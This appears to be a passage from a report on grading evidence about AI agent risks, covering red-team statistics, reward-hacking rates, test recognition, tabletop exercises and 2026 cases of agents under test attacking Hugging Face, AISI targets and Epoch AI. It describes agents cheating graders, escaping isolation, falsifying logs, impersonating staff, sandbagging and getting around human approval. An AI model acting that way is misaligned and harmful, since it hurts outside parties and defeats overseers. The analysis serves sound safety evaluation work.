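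Kaur uses these conditions to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Zero failures on 520 independent prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 per cent, since a model with that rate would pass all 520 only 0.5 per cent of the time. It is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, because such a model would pass them all 95 per cent of the time. Testers can do this calculation in advance and limit their claims to what the number of tests supports.

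This part of the argument is sound, but the paper's wording can mislead because it treats a harm category's rate as already known, when the test is meant to measure it. In practice, a company has to choose the highest failure rate it could accept, then calculate how many runs without a failure would rule out a higher one. If it could accept one unwanted deletion in 1,000 cleanup jobs, it would need about 3,000 independent runs without an unwanted deletion.

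Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1 per cent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The calculation compares a rate of 1 per cent with a rate of half that. At 1 per cent, testers would expect about five failures, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. One reproducible deletion is still enough to show that an agent *can* delete live data, even if the other 519 runs are clean. Kaur agrees that no number of clean runs can show that a system is incapable of something.

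Kaur also assumes in some calculations that the practical limit is 100,000 tests. Gray Swan's contest had more than twice that many attempts per model, but they came from a few thousand people who adapted as they went, so by Kaur's rule the number of independent trials was far smaller.

The more serious limitation is that only statistical sufficiency, meaning whether there were enough runs, has an exact test. Graders have to use judgment to assess distributional validity and structural generalization. For distributional validity, Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages. Prompts within a benchmark had a similarity score of about 0.18, compared with about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real messages. Nobody knows what score would be close enough. Kaur also acknowledges that a test of deliberate attacks should differ from ordinary conversation,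 so the low score matters much more for accidental failures. Structural generalization is just as hard to measure. Kaur suggests rewording the tests and trying unfamiliar kinds of attack, but passing those would still leave others untried.

Testers can check whether a test would have caught a failure by running it on a system known to have the problem, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a day-long red-team campaign makes an unsafe agent delete data 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If a new agent completes the campaign without deleting data, that result is nine times as likely for a safe agent as for an unsafe one. If the campaign instead makes safe agents delete data 85 per cent of the time, the same result is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe agent. Reporting only the success rate against unsafe agents would hide this difference, because it is 90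 per cent in both cases. Kaur says that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

### How instructions change the findings

Testers are more likely to find the failures they are told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-team exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026). In some, testers were told only to make the AI behave badly, while in others they were given a single risk to look for and detailed criteria for what counted as harm.

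To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them against five models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Short; medium; long | 18.0%; 14.9%; 19.2% |
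| With examples; without | 21.7%; 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm; without | 15.1%; 18.7% |
| Broad target; intermediate; very specific | 18.3%; 16.1%; 17.3% |

The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. Feffer and colleagues varied the type of harm and the level of detail themselves, so barring chance or design flaws, those changes caused the differences in results. The examples and definitions, however, came with the original five templates. Instructions with examples did much better, but the templates that contained them may have been better in other ways too. The same patterns appeared when a more capable model served as the attacker and when it served as the target, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

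The study is indirect evidence about agents because the targets wrote responses instead of acting through tools, and an AI, rather than a person, followed the instructions. Still, changing the type of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did (1.31). If two companies test their agents with different instructions and report different failure rates, the instructions could account for much of the gap.

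The testers' instructions also affect how to grade the absence of a finding. If testers were told to look for leaked passwords and reported no deletions, their report is poor evidence that the agent does not delete data. A grader should ask for the instructions, or at least a description of them if publishing the full text would help attackers.

### Gaps in the published tests

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* identifies 22 studies that meet its conditions for empirical demonstrations. Most involve malicious instructions, attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, corrupted memory or misuse of tools. Far fewer deal with human oversight, governance failures or attacks whose effects persist from one session to the next.

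| What the studies tested | Number of the 22 studies |
|---|---|
| A single agent | 16 |
| Several agents working together | 6 |
| A defence as well as an attack | 7 |

The gaps may be smaller than they appear, because the review left out studies that released no code, prompts or data. One gap exists because the review accepted only studies that included an attack. The collection therefore cannot support the claim that an agent deletes data by mistake during ordinary work.

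Results from one arrangement of agents may not apply to another. In one of the 22 studies, agents that passed work along a chain were particularly vulnerable to message tampering. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private information. These findings can both be right because the studies measured different failures under different conditions. The claim "chains of agents are insecure" is too vague to grade because it doesn't specify the failure or the conditions.

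Testing groups of agents can reveal failures that single-agent tests miss. Microsoft red-teamed a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, and observed four risks that arose only from interactions among them. Clean results from testing each agent alone would have been no evidence about those risks.

### A year of tests at Microsoft

Repeated testing can also show whether earlier warnings were right. In April 2025, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* announced a list of ways agents could fail, based largely on interviews, discussions with other companies and limited early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes a revision, published in June 2026, that was informed by 12 months of red-team tests on deployed systems.

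| Failure | Status in April 2025 | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around human approval | Listed | The most consistently exploited failure |
| Malicious instructions in outside content | Listed | Frequent, and the most reliable way in |
| Corrupting an agent's memory | Listed | Frequent, often combined with malicious outside content |
| Gradually biasing a long session | No category of its own | Highly effective and hard to detect |
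| Revealing how the system works | No category of its own | Helped make many of the most damaging attacks possible |

The tests confirmed the predictions in the first three rows, so claims about these failures can now move from "assumed" to "demonstrated" for at least some deployed systems. The finding on human approval also limits what the invented deletion test can support, because approval may prevent accidents well but still be a weak defence against an attacker. In that test, approval reduced deletions to zero in routine cleanup jobs, but Microsoft's testers got around human approval by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

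Microsoft says that the tests also falsified some predictions but does not say which, so graders can't tell which claims should lose support. Even if Microsoft named the predictions, graders would need details of the tests. For example, if testers had tried an attack on 30 systems and failed every time, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that it works on most systems, but it might still work on some.

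The confirmations are also limited because Microsoft describes frequencies in words such as "high" and gives no number of systems tested or attacks tried. Its red team looks for weaknesses, so it may often exploit a failure that real attackers seldom attempt. The evidence for the seven new categories is also mixed. The tests directly support the last two rows of the table, but Microsoft's case for adding malicious plugins rests partly on flaws and harmful software found outside its tests. A grader should record that outside evidence separately from the red-team results.

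### How much the model matters

Gray Swan's tracker shows how far results can differ when testers give many models the same tasks. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without properly doing the job, or crosses a boundary to get it done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This resembles the deletion claim, although the sample registration covers only databases.

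The table combines rates from the tracker with others published in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
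| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A threat claim based on these results should name the model. "AI agents cheat" is true of every model in the table, but the rates for the first and last differ nearly eightyfold. Naming only the developer is also too imprecise, since the three Google models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

Large gaps like these are very unlikely to be due to chance, but small ones may be. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.8 per cent from 1.1 per cent would normally take about 13,000 independent runs of each model. Gray Swan averages results over 25 scenarios, and its figures are not enough to show that Astra cheats less than Sol.

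The low rates are compatible with tests in which every model cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026 and all five cheated. This means that each model cheated at least once, as GPT-6.2 Astra also did in Gray Swan's test. It doesn't show how often they cheated, which is what the low rates measure.

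Low rates may also reflect easy tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found that some hardly ever cheated on standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find. The paper also found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88 per cent without reducing the number of tasks agents completed. A company could therefore see more cheating than Gray Swan did if its work is harder, or less if its systems offer fewer shortcuts.

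The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the results to higher-stakes settings. Two findings give this some support. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier work. InternetUA also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But neither finding shows that how often a model cheats on Gray Swan's tasks predicts how often it will cheat when managing a hospital's records. Until that claim is tested directly, it should get a lower grade than the cheating that Gray Swan observed.

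### When a model recognises a test

All these inferences assume that a model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that has learned to behave well in tests may be less careful when it sees no such clues.

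Kaur points out that models can also deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated, which could hide a dangerous ability. Testers cannot tell from a low failure rate whether any of this has happened. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent failure rate in Gray Swan's test may reflect genuinely good behaviour, but such a rate is stronger evidence about ordinary use if testers have shown that the model could not tell the scenarios from real work.

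A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises 270 of 300 tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. If those 30 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate in such work is about 10 per cent, not the 1 per cent that would follow from counting all 300. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs is evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real.

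When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does, because the testers have still shown that the system can fail. But the failure rate can be misleading. A model might take a forbidden action because it has worked out that the database is fake, but never do so to a real one. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes that agents sometimes reason openly about fooling the program that grades them. Such reasoning is good evidence that an agent knew about the grader, but not that it would behave differently without one.

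Testers can compare runs to see whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, a study of four older models, compared cheating in runs where the agent said it was in a test with cheating in runs where it said it was in real use. This comparison is worth doing, but a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the scenarios that prompt it to mention a test may differ in other ways. More realistic scenarios also help, as does checking test results against logs from ordinary use. If testers have done none of this, a suitable label for a clean result is "no failures in 300 runs; test recognition not checked".

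## Grading tabletop exercises

Unlike a red-team test, a tabletop exercise is evidence about people and institutions, such as who has the authority to act, what information is missing and which options people choose. It is not evidence that an agent will behave as it does in the script, no matter how many people take part or how senior they are.

### How an exercise runs

An exercise starts with a scenario, which describes what has happened and each player's role. A facilitator leads the discussion and asks for decisions. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, distinguishes basic exercises, in which the scenario stays the same, from advanced ones, in which pre-scripted messages called injects change it during play. In the managers' exercise from the first section, the scenario would start with an agent having deleted the customer database, and an inject half an hour later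 might be a call from a journalist who already knows. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which lists strengths and weaknesses and recommends changes to the company's plans.

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US handbook for such exercises, tells organisers to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". This makes people more willing to admit that they don't know who can revoke the agent's access. But bad decisions also have no real consequences, so a manager who calmly agrees to take the company's website down for a day might hesitate if customers were really leaving.

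In a live drill, people carry out the response instead of discussing it. During a tabletop exercise, the head of operations might estimate that restoring the database would take four hours. In a drill, staff restore it from the real backups while somebody times them, and they may find that nobody kept the password and the work takes eleven hours.

Researchers also run simulations in which a real model acts. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 games in which AI models played out nuclear crises, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. A grader should treat these games like any other test of a model. *AI Arms and Influence* acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all its findings, and that newer versions will soon replace the models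 it tested. If a model escalates in such a game, that is evidence about the model in that set-up, not about what a president would do.

| | Tabletop exercise | Live drill | Simulation with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | Managers, in discussion | Staff, on real systems | An AI agent, in a copy of the system |
| What happens | They talk through how they would restore the database | They restore it against the clock | It carries out a cleanup job |
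| A claim the result could support | Only one employee knows how to revoke the agent's access | Restoring the data takes eleven hours | This agent deletes live tables in some runs |

Whether an exercise involving AI counts as a tabletop exercise depends on what the AI does in it. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which a language model supports the human players. This is still a tabletop exercise because the organisers are studying or training the people.

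### RAND's exercises in America and Europe

RAND, an American research organisation, has built a series of exercises in which players act as a government facing an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs. The players acted as the officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Notetakers recorded the discussion. RAND analysts who had watched then searched the notes for the questions on which decisions had depended.

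*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that RAND's European arm developed with AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The exercises used the same two-turn method, with senior officials playing Cabinet members.

| | Robot Insurgency | European exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and players | Four runs in the United States; 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials | One run each in Germany, the Netherlands and France; 15 to 20 senior officials in each |
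| First turn | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles; nobody knows who is responsible | Criminals use FlowGPT, an invented model with government backing, for cyberattacks on a large scale |
| Second turn | A week later, it emerges that AI agents outside anyone's control did it; they have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories | A rival model appears that is just as capable, has few safety limits and is free for anyone to download |
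| What players wanted most | Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks; resilient infrastructure; a response plan | Agreed thresholds for a crisis; reviews of cyberdefences; independent evaluation of AI; quick international cooperation; better information from developers |

In all four American runs, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack, and for measures that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

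Other concerns came up less often. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue agent would probably have compromised the communications networks they planned to use. A grader shouldn't dismiss this concern because it came up in only one run of four, since the count measures only how readily groups think of a problem. If the government has no secure channel, the gap exists however many groups notice it.

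The European officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because nobody had agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They did this during the exercise itself, so it is direct evidence of how those officials behave without a threshold. Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but this is weaker evidence. The participants all played members of one country's Cabinet, so the pace of talks with other governments presumably came from the script or from their own expectations.

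Although the crisis in an exercise is imaginary, some exercises reproduce real difficulties, such as poor coordination. The American think tank FDD (2026) describes a NATO exercise in which some participants were in Poland and others joined remotely from their home countries. They struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and FDD quotes an observation that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

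### How much the script decides

Smith and colleagues are open about the limits of their exercise. They call their report an initial view, say that their list of missing capabilities is not exhaustive, and disclose that they made small changes to the scenario between runs. They also say that, although it is unclear how the risk of losing control of AI might materialise, they "chose to lean into" it because many people say it could be very large.

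These choices shaped the findings, because players tend to ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they were given. The script withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players were almost certain to ask for better ways of tracing attacks. Tracing is not among the main issues in the European exercises, probably because that script named criminals as the attackers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 players across ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

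The script can also determine how hopeless a situation looks. Many of the American players thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far in the story. The same players might have been confident if the agents had reached only three data centres.

Exercises are more informative when groups with different scripts identify the same need. Players in both the American and the European exercises wanted governments to be able to assess AI models themselves, or at least to depend less on what developers choose to tell them. A single storyline cannot explain this agreement, but RAND designed both sets of exercises, and both scripts gave players an AI system they could not assess. A similar finding from an unconnected organisation would add more than another RAND exercise.

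### Who plays, and how often

Four runs is a small number, and the American groups differed a great deal. The fourth run had 11 current or former officials and no analysts, while the other three together had six officials and 33 analysts. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Players' backgrounds matter when they make claims about the real world. Smith and colleagues report that players considered the government poor at shutting down compromised machines, and that opinion is much better evidence from someone who has worked on the problem than from someone who has read about it. In Europe each country had only one session, so any difference between the French and German results could simply be due to the different players.

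A longer series does not remove these problems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players represent states and companies racing to build advanced AI. Players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The participants were mostly younger, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The study uses the reflections of the three facilitators, who had also designed the game and helped write the paper. Someone independent led the sessions that collected these reflections.

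Running a tabletop exercise many times cannot correct an omission in its design. In Intelligence Rising, the company roles were large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and startups appeared only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later acknowledged that small startups were leading the development of the most innovative AI. Forty-three games could not have revealed this, because no player had the role of a startup.

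Repeated runs of one script show how much the outcome depends on the group. Organisers have to vary the script deliberately to find out which parts of it matter. Smith and colleagues say that future players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or may defend better-protected infrastructure. If players who know who attacked them still cannot agree on a response, faster tracing would not have solved their problem. The first four runs don't allow this comparison, because RAND made only small changes to sharpen the discussion, and the players changed at the same time.

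Organisers can also use one exercise to help write a plan and the next to test it. In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through how they would share information about an invented incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. This sequence is sensible, but the published evidence from the first exercise is thin. CISA's announcement, issued the next day, shows that the exercise took place and what it was for. It quotes many companies praising the event but names no weakness that the players found. *AgentBnB* lists a related problem, that organisers of cybersecurity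 exercises in general rarely formalise the lessons.

### The case for exercises, and the grade they earn

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of very advanced AI are potentially so large, and so uncertain in their details, that American policy will probably develop through crises rather than ahead of them. Governments can still prepare for those crises, and a game lets researchers explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter. An unprecedented event has no incident reports, and nobody can run a drill of a president choosing between confronting China and asking for its help. An exercise may therefore be the only way to find certain gaps before the event happens.

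Tabletop exercises are good at raising questions that nobody has thought to ask, such as whether the backups and the database share an account. Once somebody asks, a technician can check the records in a minute, and simple checks like this would find many of the same gaps. An exercise also takes only two hours of senior people's time.

A gap that players find in a tabletop exercise may be real even if the scenario is far-fetched, but an exercise that reveals no gaps is poor evidence that an organisation is ready. Players can say "we would restore from backup" and move on without anyone in the room knowing that the backup is empty.

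A grader could use these labels for claims about the response:

- **Raised in an exercise:** players said that something was missing or would go wrong.
- **Observed in an exercise:** the choice or the problem occurred among the players themselves.
- **Confirmed outside the exercise:** records, a drill or a real incident show the same thing.

Each label should come with the number of runs and the kind of players. "Observed in four runs, with mostly analysts playing" is more useful than "observed" alone.

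### Two claims from one exercise

Robot Insurgency can be cited for a claim about officials and for a claim about agents, and the two deserve very different grades.

| | Claim about the response | Claim about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Senior US officials would respond to a major cyberattack in incompatible ways depending on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI agent | AI agents that nobody controls spread through infrastructure worldwide and take over factories |
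| What happened in the exercise | Players in all four runs tied their response to the culprit | The facilitator's team told the players that it had happened |
| Main weakness | Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and nothing real was at stake | No agent took part |
| Grade | Observed in an exercise | Assumed |
| What would raise it | Records of how officials decided in a real attack of unknown origin | Tests of agents, or incidents |

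A stronger version of the response claim, that the United States *cannot* trace such an attack in time, would get a lower grade. Players said they needed a better capability, but nobody in the exercise tried to trace an attack, so the stronger claim is only "raised". Agencies could test it by giving their analysts a simulated attack to trace and a deadline.

The agent claim is graded "assumed", the lowest grade in the sample registration, and repeating the exercise or using more senior players cannot raise it. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access or even power and water. Their expectation deserves attention as expert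 opinion because they know their own models. Rehearsing the aftermath adds no evidence for it, since they had to pick some disaster to rehearse.

A script may rest on good evidence. The European scenario, for example, drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which documents criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. A claim about such attacks should be graded on that documentation, and citing the exercise as further support counts the same evidence twice.

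## When a test becomes an incident

In 2026, agents under test acted against real organisations in at least three documented cases. Each case is evidence both as a test and as an incident, which the previous sections treated as separate sources.

The definition of an incident excludes planned exercises, but these cases still count because actions outside the limits the organisers set are not part of the planned exercise. For example, if an agent attacks a stranger's website during a test, the attack is an incident.

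### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the open internet.

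The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the test reach the public internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Last day of the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems |
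| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July they took an internal service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. Hacking tests resumed two days later.

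The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside Hugging Face, they used an account belonging to a customer of another company and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

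The evidence for this harm is unusually good because the source and the victim confirm each other's accounts, which is rare in incident reports. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

The best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's reconstruction contains 17,613 actions.

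Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR's account deserves more weight because it is based on the agents' reasoning at the time, recorded in about 1,300 transcripts.

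METR's investigation has limits. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small, but larger ones would have been harder to spot. The sample registration guards against such falsification by requiring logs that the agent could not edit.

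### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

AISI, the British body that ran the simulated test of GPT-6 Astra described in the section on red-team results, had its own incident less than two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was testing seven models on hacking challenges set in simulated networks, and had deliberately allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

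Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

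AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that some actions had a limited real-world effect. It also says that in several cases the actions failed only because people were vigilant. "Real people targeted; no harm found" is a fair entry for the consequence, but "no effect" would be wrong.

Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs, and apparently nine of those (21 per cent) went wrong. That rate could greatly overstate how often a Mythos 5 agent would start such an attack by itself, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and material for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent.

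### The attempts on Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data about AI progress. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises the accounts that Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published on 13 November. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist. Trajectory Labs then redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one twice. Supervision had also lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

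Neely says nobody was harmed. Epoch AI's staff did have to spend time investigating, and strangers' software had used their names. Whether this counts as a consequence for Epoch AI depends on the codebook. Epoch AI has since proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before testing, monitor the test while it runs and report fully afterwards.

### Four questions instead of one label

A grader can describe each case by answering four questions separately.

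| Question | Hugging Face | AISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the setting a test? | Yes, a developer's internal hacking test | Yes, a government body's hacking test | Yes, an outside company's alignment test |
| Was the action instructed? | No | No | No, though the agents were told never to give up |
| Was a real party affected? | Yes, with private code, data and credentials taken | Yes, people were targeted, but no harm found | Yes, staff were impersonated, but no private data accessed |
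| Were safeguards removed for the test? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The second row needs care because OpenAI and AISI had asked their agents to hack something. A grader should enter "no" if the operator did not direct the agent at the actual target, and add a note that the task involved hacking. AISI had set a challenge on a simulated network, and nobody had told the agents to deceive the maintainer of a real project. Semafor reasoned that the agents in this test were doing what was asked of them, but that is true only of the kind of action they took.

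The last entry for Epoch AI is "unknown" because Neely's account does not say whether any safeguards were disabled.

If a catalogue allows only one label per case, recording the Hugging Face case as a test that demonstrated a capability would omit that a company lost private code. If the case is instead recorded as an incident with realized harm, the entry would omit that safeguards were missing and the model was unreleased. A reader could then think that a commercially available agent had broken into a company during routine office work.

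Neither "incident" nor "test" describes AISI's case well. Calling it an incident groups it with the Hugging Face intrusion, although nobody has found any harm, and if it is called a test, it looks like any other simulated attack, even though a real maintainer had to fend it off. A combined label such as "test-related incident" would fit all three cases but hide that only one had serious known consequences.

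Even the date depends on which event counts as the incident. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face case as incident 1604 and dates it 11 July 2026, the day the agents entered the company's live systems. Someone studying how well developers contain their agents would choose 8 July, when agents in this test got past OpenAI's controls, or an even earlier date.

A grader can build a short label from the answers, as with the registry's fields. The Hugging Face case could be labeled "internal test; uninstructed; realized harm; safeguards reduced; confirmed by both companies". AISI's could be labeled "government test; uninstructed; real people targeted, no harm found; safeguards off; reported by the tester".

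### The US agencies' definition of a control incident

In October 2026 three US agencies published a definition that does not depend on whether the setting was a test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The NSA is the National Security Agency. The agencies use the term "SI control incident", in which SI stands for super intelligence, for an event that meets these conditions:

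- One or more agents take significant uninstructed actions.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

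The condition about instructions separates cases that a harm-based definition would group together. If an attacker had used EchoLeak to steal a customer's emails, the theft would not have been a control incident, because the attacker would have directed the assistant. The Replit deletion probably was a control incident, because the customer had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

The Hugging Face case fits the definition easily, because OpenAI had isolated the agents and they defeated the isolation. Many of them were carrying out assignments from other agents, though. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. It would be odd to call their actions "instructed" just because another agent assigned them. The definition allows for several agents acting together, so a grader can treat them as a group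 and ask whether anyone outside the group ordered the attack, which nobody did.

Whether AISI's case qualifies as an incident depends on the word "implicit". AISI had permitted internet access and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. However, a challenge set on a simulated network implies that real people are not targets, and AISI itself describes the actions as beyond the scope of the test. The case therefore qualifies, though a clear written rule would have made this less debatable.

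All three events probably qualify as incidents under Epoch AI's criteria. The two returns to the live site are the clearest cases, because Trajectory Labs had by then redirected the agents to a copy. The earlier event is more debatable. Telling an agent never to give up does not direct it to impersonate anyone, but a grader would still have to argue that an unwritten rule forbade the impersonation and that the action was "significant".

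The definition therefore treats a company that lost private code the same as a website that lost nothing. This makes it useful for studying how agents behave and deciding what developers should report, but harm still has to be assessed separately. The agencies leave severity to a separate score, which they list as future work.

They also distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The events of July were a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, so a catalogue that recorded only one would omit either the source or the target.

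The OECD and the US agencies use "near miss" differently, which can confuse graders who use both sets of terms. AISI's case fits the OECD's sense well, because it could have caused harm but apparently did not. The US agencies use the term for an event that could have become a control incident but did not, so they would count AISI's case as a full incident.

### Do these cases apply to ordinary use?

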